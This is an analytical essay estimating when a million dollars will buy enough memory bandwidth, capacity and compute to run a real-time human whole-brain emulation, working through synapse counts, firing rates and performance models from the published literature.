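# When hardware for whole-brain emulation will cost a million dollars: forecasts from memory bandwidth

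## The forecast and the argument behind it

Whole-brain emulation is the proposed copying of a particular brain into software by scanning it in fine detail, turning the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Much of the difficulty lies in scanning the brain and working out how each part behaves, but running the model would also take a powerful computer, because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another. One forecast is that a computer able to run such a model as fast as a living brain will cost about a million dollars at some point between 2025 and 2030. The forecast is based on the growth of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read and write data in its memory.

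### Simulation and emulation

The usual definition of emulation comes from a distinction in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally in a footnote. Suppose the brain has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for its inputs, and its outputs are a function g of the state. A program has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The program simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one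 relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match, not because G was chosen to make them match. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that this definition of emulation is too strict for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system drifts away from any model of it that starts from a slightly different state. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise.

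Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

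An emulation has to store the state of a particular brain, synapse by synapse. A simulation that doesn't reproduce a particular brain can avoid this. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with a hundred billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses on a cluster of only 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. He stored no connections; the program regenerated them from a rule whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom call the method "rather ill suited for brain emulation". A short formula can generate random wiring, but it can't reproduce a particular person's wiring, with the connection strengths left by a lifetime of learning. Each synapse therefore needs a stored record. For simple neurons the roadmap allows eight bytes per connection, four to identify it and four for its current state.

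### How much biology, and how fast

The largest uncertainty in the subject is the level of detail required, meaning how much of the biology a model must keep. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt an eleven-step scale for this from the neuroscientist John Fiala. Level 4 is the spiking neural network, in which a few variables determine when each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse passes the signal on. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages along the branches of the cell. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Deeper levels add proteins, single molecules and finally quantum states. An informal poll of the workshop put the necessary level somewhere from 4 to 6, though two participants thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4, and more probably level 6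 or deeper.

All of this assumes what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which the details stop mattering to what happens above. If no such level exists, emulation may be infeasible at any price. The million-dollar forecast in effect assumes that level 4 is detailed enough. Level 4 is at the cheap end of the range, since the roadmap's storage estimate grows more than a hundredfold between levels 4 and 6.

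A model runs in real time if it computes one second of brain activity in one second. The bandwidth it needs is proportional to its speed, so a model running at a tenth of real time needs a tenth of the bandwidth. It still needs all of the memory, because the computer must store a record for every synapse, no matter how rarely each record is read.

The memory bandwidth needed also depends on how the simulation is updated. A clock-driven simulation updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, often a millisecond or less. An event-driven simulation reads or updates a synapse only when a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons send, reaches it. Each arrival is called a synaptic event. Most synapses receive no spike in any given millisecond, so an event-driven simulation can skip most of its synapse records.

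### Four properties of a computer's memory

One example is a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, AI chips released in 2022. Each can hold 80 gigabytes of data (its memory capacity) in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor.

The processor's memory bandwidth is roughly 3 terabytes per second, enough to read everything in its memory about 40 times a second. That is slow for a clock-driven brain model, which has to go through all of its synapses a thousand times a second.

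Latency is the delay between requesting a piece of data and receiving it, a few hundred nanoseconds on such a chip. It can change independently of bandwidth. If each request takes 500 nanoseconds, the processor can still draw 3 terabytes per second by keeping requests for about 1.5 megabytes of data in progress at once. Engineers can add bandwidth by putting more channels side by side, but this doesn't shorten the delay for any one item.

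Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data pass between chips or between servers. The links inside a server carry several hundred gigabytes per second for each chip, while the network connection to the next server carries about 50. A model of a human brain will not fit in one server, so a spike that starts on one machine often has to reach synapses on another.

Synapse records make up most of the data that a brain model stores and moves. When a neuron fires, the computer looks up the thousands of synapses that the neuron feeds, reads their strengths, adds their effects to the receiving neurons and, if the model learns, writes the changed strengths back. Each record requires little arithmetic, but the processor can hold only tens of megabytes on the chip. A synapse's record is therefore replaced by others long before the synapse is active again, and nearly every record has to be fetched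 from memory each time it is used.

### The four premises

The forecast can be set out as an argument with four premises, of which the last contains the date:

1. Running a human brain emulation in real time, at a given level of detail, takes a certain number of bytes per second to and from memory.
2. This traffic is what limits the machine. A computer that can handle it will have enough arithmetic, memory capacity and interconnect, or can get them for little extra money.
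3. The bandwidth that a dollar buys in commodity hardware (processors and memory sold in volume on the open market) grows at a steady rate, with a constant doubling time.
4. At that rate, a million dollars buys the necessary bandwidth at some point between 2025 and 2030.

Suppose the reference case, a real-time emulation with simple spiking neurons and event-driven synapses, needs about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory and a petabyte per second of memory traffic. A million dollars then has to buy a million gigabytes per second, so for this case the forecast comes true in the year when one dollar buys one gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, provided that the same dollar also buys a gigabyte of memory. That condition is easy to overlook, and it is the weakest point in the claim that traffic limits the machine, because capacity could be the limit instead.

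When hardware improves exponentially at a steady rate, even a large error in the estimated requirement changes the forecast date relatively little. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, a tenfold error in the complexity of the model shifts the date by only about five years, so they see no need for exact numbers. That is reasonable for a forecast that reaches into the middle of the century, but a window from 2025 to 2030 is only five years wide, so a tenfold error would shift the date by about the width of the window.

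A mistake about which component limits the machine does more harm, because the forecast then follows the price of the wrong one. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that a slow-moving technology outside that fraction can hold up all the rest. He is discussing the whole project, including scanning, but the objection applies equally to the components of the computer.

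### What "a million dollars" means

The million dollars is the price of buying a complete computer outright, including its processors, memory, links, boards and cabinets, and is measured in dollars of the year of purchase. It excludes electricity, cooling, staff, the building and the work of obtaining an emulation to run.

That last omission is large. Cannell (2023), in *WBE*, divides the cost of emulation into scan costs, imaging costs and run costs, and the machine counts only toward run costs. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks recent advances could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, and a human has more than a thousand times as many. The forecast could therefore be right about when a million-dollar machine will exist, even if there is no human emulation to run on it for decades.

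Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap also used a million-dollar threshold. For each level of detail, it gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough memory, or enough processing power. They adjusted their price data to 2007 dollars. $1 million in 2007 is very roughly $1.5 million in 2025, a difference of less than one doubling.

An hourly figure is easier than a purchase price to compare with a wage or the rent of a cloud server. AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI development, spreads a machine's price over five years of use in *Costs of human-level hardware*, an analysis at 2015 prices. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, a million dollars comes to about $23 an hour, excluding electricity and interest. This assumes that the machine runs day and night; if it is idle half the time, each hour of use costs about $46. The threshold matters economically because an hour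 on the machine at real-time speed is also an hour of the emulated person's life, and one motive for emulation that Cannell discusses is the use of uploaded brains as workers.

### Where the argument comes from

No single source appears to state the whole forecast, with its premises, price and dates. People have long based such forecasts on hardware. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites classic forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil of when available computers would be "equivalent" to the brain. Both counted arithmetic operations. Kurzweil, for instance, multiplied a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and by 200 calculations per second.

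Sandberg and Bostrom came closer to the memory argument but did not quite make it. Their computing appendix fits trends to processing speed, processing power per dollar, memory capacity per dollar, and the access times of memory and discs, but not to memory bandwidth. The closest measure is access time, a form of latency, which took 18.9 years to improve tenfold on their data. Memory capacity per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At those rates, the amount of memory a dollar buys grows nearly 9,000-fold in the time it takes access times to improve tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that updating all of the stored data will take increasingly long, and that designers may have to use many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones. Among other people's estimates of the brain's demands, they list one by Fiala in terabytes per second, but they never estimate what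 that bandwidth would cost. Their dates depend only on memory capacity and processing power, and they consider processing power the more serious problem. Liu and Writer, who turned the roadmap into a script for the video channel Rational Animations, likewise say that memory and data transfer will probably be solved before processing power.

The 2015 calculation by AI Impacts is much nearer to the forecast. It measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a computer can follow the links of a large network and depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. Hardware to match the brain on this measure cost between $200 million and $7 billion, and AI Impacts estimated that the price would fall tenfold every four years. AI Impacts does not extend the trend to one million dollars, but doing so gives a date of about 2024 from the low estimate and about 2030 from the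 high one, almost exactly the window of the forecast. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts inferred the rate of decline from the relation between TEPS and ordinary arithmetic performance, which assumes that communication gets cheaper as fast as arithmetic does. The reason for arguing from bandwidth is that this assumption may be false. TEPS also can't be converted directly into memory bandwidth, because a traversed edge is not a fixed number of bytes and the measure also depends on the links between machines.

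The most direct modern statement of the forecast is Michael Andregg's talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023). Andregg founded Fathom Radiant, a company that builds optical computers, and he spoke at Foresight Institute's two-day meeting in Oxford (*2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). According to Foresight's summary of the talk, he divided the requirement into memory, interconnects and processors, and suggested that running a brain may be less demanding than people assume, especially if a circuit-level simulation is enough. He gave a price for network links and argued that hardware estimates often overlook communication. One would expect that emphasis from someone in his business, but it is no reason to think he is wrong. He expected the requirements to ease within five to ten years of May 2023, or between 2028 and 2033. The summary contains no million-dollar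 figure and no growth rate for memory bandwidth, so it supports the general shape of the forecast but only part of its window.

Researchers writing more recently agree that moving data matters more than arithmetic, but they differ on which kind of movement is the main constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at mammalian scale. Schons, a member of the same team, instead blames "memory walls" in his own essay, meaning the difficulty of reading and writing data quickly enough. He estimates that a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. Only his account matches the forecast's premise that memory bandwidth is the main constraint. A budget of one million dollars would cover 20,000 processors only if they cost no more than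 $50 each.

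## How much memory traffic a human brain emulation produces

An emulation's memory traffic has two sources, the synapse records and the states of the neurons. A simple neuron's state is a handful of numbers, such as the voltage across the cell's membrane. Three formulas give the traffic in bytes per second:

- Event-driven synapses: synapses × mean firing rate × bytes per synapse
- Clock-driven synapses: synapses × bytes per synapse ÷ time step
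- Neurons: neurons × bytes of state × 2 ÷ time step

In the event-driven formula, synapses × mean firing rate is the number of synaptic events per second, and the processor fetches one record for each event. A real synapse often releases no transmitter when a spike reaches it, but the processor still has to fetch the record to compute whether the synapse releases any. The firing rate is averaged over synapses rather than over neurons, so a neuron that feeds ten thousand synapses counts ten times as much as one that feeds a thousand.

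The clock-driven formula does not include the firing rate because the processor goes through every record at every step. The neuron formula has a factor of 2 because a neuron's voltage changes constantly, so the processor reads the old value and writes a new one. The two synapse formulas count only reads, which is right for a model whose synapses never change. A model that learns also has to write updated synapse values, so the formulas underestimate its traffic.

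### The reference case worked through

The reference case has 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses at eight bytes each, or 800 terabytes of storage. If each synapse receives one spike per second on average, the machine reads each synapse's eight bytes about once a second, so the synaptic traffic is 800 terabytes per second. The two figures match only because of the assumed spike rate. Two spikes per second would double the traffic but leave the storage unchanged.

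Suppose each neuron has 16 bytes of state, or four 32-bit numbers, and the program updates all 86 billion neurons every millisecond. The traffic is then 86 billion × 16 bytes × 2 ÷ 0.001 seconds, or about 2.8 petabytes per second. The neurons take up only 1.4 terabytes of memory, a tiny fraction of what the synapses need, but they produce more than three times as much traffic as the synapses because the program visits each neuron a thousand times a second and each synapse only once.

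Most of that effort goes into the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put 69 billion of the brain's neurons there, in a tenth of its volume. Nearly all of them are granule cells, very small neurons with about four inputs each. If each input carries one spike per second, a granule cell receives four spikes a second, so updating it a thousand times a second is wasteful. Between spikes, the voltage of a simple model neuron decays along a fixed curve, so the program can wait for a spike and then calculate the whole decay at once. Updating the granule cells this way takes about 9 terabytes per second of memory traffic, which is negligible. Updating the other 17 billion neurons every millisecond requires about 0.5 petabytes per second.

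Updating each of those 17 billion neurons once per millisecond produces less memory traffic than updating it every time a spike arrives. These neurons have nearly all of the synapses, roughly 6,000 each on the reference figures, so about six spikes reach each of them every millisecond.

The total is about 1.3 petabytes per second. The forecast uses round figures of 1 petabyte per second of traffic and 1 petabyte of memory. Rounding the traffic down makes the forecast optimistic, though perhaps only slightly. The states of the 17 billion neurons occupy about 270 gigabytes. A machine with more than five thousand processors could hold them in fast on-chip memory, at 50 megabytes per chip, and most of the neuron traffic would then never reach main memory. A machine with fewer, larger chips couldn't do this.

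A clock-driven version of the same model, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, produces synaptic traffic of 10¹⁴ × 8 ÷ 0.0001, or 8 exabytes (8,000 petabytes) per second. That is ten thousand times the event-driven figure. The ratio between the two methods is 1 ÷ (firing rate × time step), so it doesn't depend on the number of synapses or the bytes per synapse. With steps of 1 millisecond, the ratio is still a thousand.

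For simple synapses, the event-driven method loses no accuracy. When a spike arrives, the current in the receiving neuron rises and then fades over some milliseconds. In a simple model this response always has the same shape and only its size varies, so the program can add each new spike to a running total for the receiving neuron and ignore the synapse until its next spike. However, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, most frameworks for running brain models on graphics processors still lack event-driven operations. They also warn that the savings shrink in dense networks with many spikes, where keeping track of events takes a lot of work.

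### How firm the inputs are

#### Synapses

A hundred trillion synapses is a low estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the most precise count they cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, for the neocortex alone. At eight bytes per synapse, the neocortex would need about 1.3 petabytes. They also estimate that a single mammalian neuron has 8,000 to 30,000 synapses, which gives a similar range of 136 to 510 trillion for 17 billion neurons.

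The cerebellum probably adds little, despite its many neurons. A Japanese model of the human cerebellum, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses. The reference case uses a round number of synapses. A central estimate might be 200 trillion, which would double both the storage and the synaptic traffic.

#### Firing rate

Carlsmith's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At eight bytes per event, that is between 80 terabytes and 8 petabytes per second. The reference case has 10¹⁴ events per second, which is the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale but is calculated from his lowest synapse count and highest firing rate.

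Direct recordings suggest somewhat higher rates. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, and that some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 during a task. These recordings are probably biased upwards, because electrodes pick up busy neurons easily and may miss silent ones. Spikes also use a lot of energy, and the brain's supply is limited, which suggests that the average over all neurons is low. One spike per second is a reasonable compromise between the two kinds of evidence. If the true mean were 4 spikes per second, synaptic traffic would be 3.2 petabytes per second.

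A machine that runs in real time also has to keep up when activity rises above the mean. Lu and colleagues ran their human-scale model, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, at average rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. At 7 spikes per second, the reference case would produce 5.6 petabytes of memory traffic per second. A living brain is unlikely to reach that rate everywhere at once, except perhaps in a seizure, but a machine with no spare bandwidth would fall behind during any burst.

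#### Bytes per synapse

Large simulations have used about as many bytes per synapse as the roadmap allows. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights of his 2005 model, or ten bytes for each of its quadrillion synapses. Lu and colleagues fitted 47.8 trillion synapses onto 14,012 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each, so they used at most about 4.7 bytes per synapse.

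Each synapse can be stored in somewhat fewer bytes. A four-byte number can distinguish about 4.3 billion neurons, too few for a whole brain, but if each processor numbers only the neurons it holds, three or four bytes are plenty. Real synapses are noisy, so one or two bytes may be enough for the strength. A total of four bytes per synapse is ambitious and eight is comfortable, provided that the synapse has no other changing properties.

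#### Learning

In the reference case the synapses never change. A common learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule requires the processor to write the synapse's record back after each event, so it moves 16 bytes instead of eight, and synaptic traffic doubles to 1.6 petabytes per second. The rule also applies when the receiving neuron fires, and going through all of that neuron's incoming synapses at that point would double traffic again. The program can avoid this second pass by keeping a short log of each neuron's recent spikes and correcting a synapse the next time a spike arrives there.

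Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of their hardware estimates and say that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calls this the "frozen-weights" approximation and suggests that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer. The doubled figure is therefore the right one for an emulation that needs to form new memories.

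#### Wasted bytes

These figures count only the bytes that the program uses. Memory chips deliver data in bursts, typically of 32 or 64 bytes, so fetching one isolated eight-byte record takes four to eight times the bandwidth that the formula implies. Storing the synapses fed by one neuron side by side and reading them together avoids this waste. That is easy on a single processor, but if a neuron's 6,000 synapses were spread evenly across ten thousand processors, there would be an average of less than one record per processor, and nearly every fetch would waste bandwidth.

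Most of the brain's connections are short, which helps limit wasted traffic. In Lu and colleagues' model, only about 29 percent of connections in the cortex go to other regions. If each processor holds a compact piece of the brain, most of a neuron's synapse records will be on a few processors. Some waste is still likely, and it could easily exceed the 0.3 petabytes dropped by rounding 1.3 petabytes down to 1.

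The table below combines the inputs into a low and a high variant of the reference case. It leaves out wasted bytes, and the traffic in each row includes about 0.5 petabytes per second for neurons.

| Variant | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Bytes moved per event | Memory | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 PB | 0.6 PB/s |
| Reference | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 8 | 0.8 PB | 1.3 PB/s |
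| High, with learning | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 16 | 8 PB | 17 PB/s |
| Clock-driven synapses, 0.1 ms steps | 10¹⁴ | any | 8 per step | 0.8 PB | 8,000 PB/s |

The low variant cuts synaptic traffic twentyfold, to 40 terabytes per second. The neurons must still be updated, so total traffic falls only by about half unless the neuron states stay on the chips. The high variant has about 13 times the traffic of the reference case. A forecast that starts from 1 petabyte per second could therefore underestimate traffic by much more than it could overestimate it.

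### More detailed neurons and synapses

Everything above assumes simple spiking neurons, which may not be enough. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the longer report, defines a minimal brain emulation as one that covers approximately all of the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes different cell types, uses at least point neurons (neurons without branches) and runs at the timescale of spikes. The reference case could meet that standard. It falls well short of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons) describes as having neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

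Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for a simple model and a moderately complex one, to see how much more a detailed emulation would require. The simple model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, in which incoming current charges the cell, the charge leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when its voltage passes a threshold. Simulating such a neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond.

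The moderately complex model uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Their equations track the sodium and potassium currents through the membrane and the opening and closing of the channels that carry them, which takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Each neuron has five compartments, so that different branches can have different voltages. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a limited supply of transmitter, and the supply then recovers. A recently active synapse is therefore weaker for a while, an effect called short-term plasticity.

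Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain takes about 10 exaflop/s (10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. They don't specify in their summary which of the two models these figures are for. The forum memo gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for the moderately complex model, so the 10 exaflop/s are presumably for that model too. The memo is second-hand, and its author says that the AI model Claude wrote most of its appendices, but its figure passes a simple check. The memo attributes 98 percent of the operations to synapses. The remaining 2 percent, divided among 86 billion neurons with five compartments each, is about 650 operations per compartment per millisecond, which is within the usual range for Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

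Operations per second don't measure memory traffic, but we can estimate it from the memory figure. Zanichelli and colleagues assume time steps of 0.1 milliseconds for the clock-driven version, or ten thousand steps a second. If the machine reads and rewrites 1 to 3 petabytes at each step, it moves 20 to 60 exabytes per second, at least twenty thousand times as much as the rounded reference case.

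An event-driven version produces far less memory traffic, though most of it may come from neurons instead of synapses. At one spike per neuron per second, the machine would read 1 to 3 petabytes of synapse state every second and write up to the same amount back, since these synapses change with every spike. The total is 2 to 6 petabytes per second. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and are hard to make event-driven, so Zanichelli and colleagues keep them clock-driven even in this version. Each neuron has five compartments with at least four variables each, or at least 80 bytes of state. Reading and writing that for 86 billion neurons every 0.1 milliseconds takes about 140 petabytes per second.

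Most of that is avoidable. A spike usually takes about a millisecond to reach and affect even a nearby neuron, so the program can load a neuron, calculate ten steps in a row and only then write it back. This reduces the neuron traffic to about 14 petabytes per second. Granule cells have only a few short branches, and modelling each one as a single compartment would reduce the traffic further, to about 5 petabytes per second. An event-driven emulation at this level of detail would then produce roughly 7 to 20 petabytes per second, or about ten times the reference case.

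Published estimates differ on how much arithmetic the event-driven method saves. The memo puts the requirement at 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the total falls by several orders of magnitude, even with the more complex neurons. They can't both be right about the human brain. If neurons account for 2 percent of the original work and the method doesn't reduce that part, the total can fall at most fiftyfold. Schons gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses, or between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which fits the event-driven estimate. The 10 exaflop/s figure would mean more than 100 million operations per second per neuron.

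The estimates agree better on memory. Schons allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for each neuron and its synapses, or 0.09 to 9 petabytes for the brain. The reference case averages about 9 kilobytes per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 3 petabytes, but they count only the variables that change during a run. The list of which neuron connects to which would add about 0.4 petabytes for 100 trillion synapses. The memo's estimate of 3 to 5 petabytes includes that list and the extra variables needed for learning. One petabyte of memory is probably too little for anything more realistic than the reference case.

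Uncertainty about synapses and firing rates is minor compared with uncertainty about how much biological detail an emulation needs. The low and high variants of the reference case differ in traffic by a factor of about 30. Zanichelli and colleagues summarize the requirements in the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The roadmap's storage requirements run from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. The low end is about 0.6 petabytes, close to the reference case, and the high end is more than a trillion times larger. One can put useful limits on the traffic of a simple spiking model, but nobody can yet do so for an emulation at whatever level of detail turns out to be necessary.

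### Reasons to expect a smaller requirement

One argument for a smaller machine is that people can't have learned enough to fill their synapses. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds and has roughly 100,000 synapses for each second. A person is unlikely to learn 100,000 new facts worth keeping every second, awake and asleep. Much of the wiring is probably redundant, or a product of growth rather than experience, and a well-designed program might store everything the person knows in far less space. Language models make this more plausible, since they hold a great deal of general knowledge in a few hundred billion to a few trillion numbers.

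This is a good argument about the memory needed to match human abilities, but it is weaker for memory traffic. A compact network tends to use a large share of its parameters all the time, while the brain uses few of its huge number of synapses at any moment. Compared with the synapses in the reference case, a dense network that reads all of its trillion one-byte parameters a hundred times a second would need about 1/800 of the memory but produce 1/8 of the traffic, or 100 terabytes per second.

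The argument hardly helps with emulation, because a redundant synapse still passes on spikes that affect when other neurons fire. Modelers could leave it out only after showing that its absence makes no difference, which would take the kind of understanding they hope to do without. The memo lists pruning synapses among the most important ways to save memory, but its author concedes that the estimated size of the saving is not well grounded.

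Carlsmith's estimates are also low, and they too concern abilities, which a machine could match without containing anything that resembles a neuron. He considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible for performing tasks as well as a human brain, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. By his own count of synaptic events, this range amounts to between about one and about a hundred operations per event. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ operations per second are needed. These estimates assume that the software exists and that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, so they can't show that a low bandwidth would be enough.

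### Reasons to expect a larger one

The reasons for a larger requirement mostly concern emulation. Some are about dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Parts of a dendrite can produce local spikes and combine their inputs before anything reaches the cell body, and a point neuron can't reproduce this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith's view that two to five compartments often capture enough of this behavior, but add that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Using 500 compartments instead of five would raise the neuron traffic in the event-driven estimate from 14 petabytes per second to 1.4 exabytes per second. Schons writes that a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters. Storing that many four-byte numbers for every neuron in the brain would take about 17 petabytes.

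Other omissions are glial cells, which support neurons and respond to their activity, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues leave both out of their hardware estimates. Neuromodulation is complicated because hundreds of neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) may act in different combinations, but many of these signals last for seconds or longer, so a program doesn't need to update them every millisecond.

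Memory traffic depends as much on how often variables change as on how many there are. Suppose that neuromodulation adds one four-byte number to every synapse. This takes 0.4 petabytes of memory, however slowly the number changes. Reading and rewriting it once a second adds 0.8 petabytes per second of traffic, as much as all of the synaptic traffic in the reference case. Doing so every ten seconds adds a tenth as much. If the number describes a patch of tissue instead of a single synapse, it adds almost no memory or traffic. Slow chemistry is therefore more likely to strain the machine's memory capacity than its bandwidth, unless it turns out that the emulation must update it at every synapse every second.

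An emulation that runs for days may depend on this chemistry even if one that runs for a minute does not. The memo argues that the fast signalling between neurons is fairly robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but that the rules by which synapses change are delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might at first be recognisable as the original person and then gradually change, much as people do on a long course of medication. A computer that only has to match human abilities doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't have to remain a particular person.

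## Whether arithmetic, bandwidth, capacity or links set the limit

The forecast's second premise is that memory traffic limits the machine, so a computer that can move a petabyte per second either has enough of everything else or can get it cheaply. A rough test is to count the processors the reference case would need for each resource alone. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, moves about 3.35 terabytes per second and holds 80 gigabytes. The reference case would need at most 16 of these chips for arithmetic, about 300 for bandwidth and 12,500 to hold a petabyte.

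Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than arithmetic, as the forecast assumes, but on this chip memory capacity is about 40 times tighter than bandwidth. The links between machines could also set the limit. They could cost a hundred thousand dollars or tens of millions, depending on how the designers divide the brain among the machines.

### Arithmetic

Whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits a program's speed depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. If a program performs I operations per byte and the memory delivers B bytes per second, the processor can't do more than I × B operations per second. It also can't exceed its peak arithmetic speed, P, so its speed is at most the lesser of P and I × B. Computer architects call this the roofline rule because, on a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes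 upward and then goes flat.

The slope meets the flat part at P ÷ B, which for the H100 is 20 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth sets the limit below that intensity, and arithmetic sets it above.

Simulating a synaptic event takes far too few operations per byte to reach an H100's peak speed. Finding the receiving neuron, timing the spike's effect and adding the synapse's strength takes about four operations on eight bytes, or half an operation per byte. At that ratio, memory bandwidth limits an H100 to 1.7 trillion operations per second, 2.5 percent of its peak. Bandwidth would still be the limit at 40 operations per event, which is only five per byte.

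The reference case has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, which take 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Updating the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum every millisecond, at 4 to 40 operations each, adds between 0.7 × 10¹⁴ and 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which 16 chips could perform at peak speed. No program reaches a chip's peak, but even at 5 percent of it the arithmetic would need only about 320 chips, roughly as many as the bandwidth requires.

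When neurons are modelled in more detail, arithmetic can limit the emulation as much as bandwidth does. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes about 650 operations per millisecond. If the program loads the compartment's 16 bytes, calculates ten steps and then writes the 16 bytes back, it performs about 20 operations per byte moved, which is the H100's balance point. The neurons of the five-compartment emulation would need about 4,000 H100s for arithmetic and about the same number for bandwidth.

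### Performance models of neural simulations

The roofline rule gives only an upper limit on speed, because it assumes that data arrive in a smooth stream. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, by Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019) of the Blue Brain Project, gives a more detailed analysis. They calculated how long each step of a simulation should take, checked the results against benchmarks, and looked for the hardware component that limited the speed. For a single processor, they compared the time needed for arithmetic with the time data take to travel from main memory through each level of cache, the small fast memories on the chip. For a cluster, they added the delays and transfer times of messages. Their machine used an Intel server processor that ran 18 threads (streams of instructions) at once and had a memory bandwidth of 105 gigabytes per second, with a balance point of about 13 operations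 per byte.

They applied this to three published brain models. The Brunel model has point neurons with current-based synapses, in which each spike adds a fixed pulse of current to the receiving cell. The Simplified model also has point neurons, but its synapses are conductance-based, so the current depends on the receiving cell's voltage and the program recalculates it at every time step. The Reconstructed model also has conductance-based synapses, but its neurons include all their branches and come from a digital reconstruction of a small piece of cortex.

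All three models used more than 90 percent of the available memory bandwidth well before all 18 threads were busy. Past that point, additional threads mostly wait. The type of synapse had more effect on how quickly a model saturated the bandwidth than the amount of branching did, although Cremonesi and Schürmann had expected branching to decide it. The two conductance-based models reached saturation with almost the same number of threads, even though one has simple neurons and the other very elaborate ones. The current-based model needed more threads.

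Simulating one neuron for one millisecond moves about 8 kilobytes of data in the Brunel model, 130 kilobytes in the Simplified model and 59 megabytes in the Reconstructed model. One processor with its memory fully loaded can therefore run roughly 10,000 Brunel neurons or 1,000 Simplified neurons in real time.

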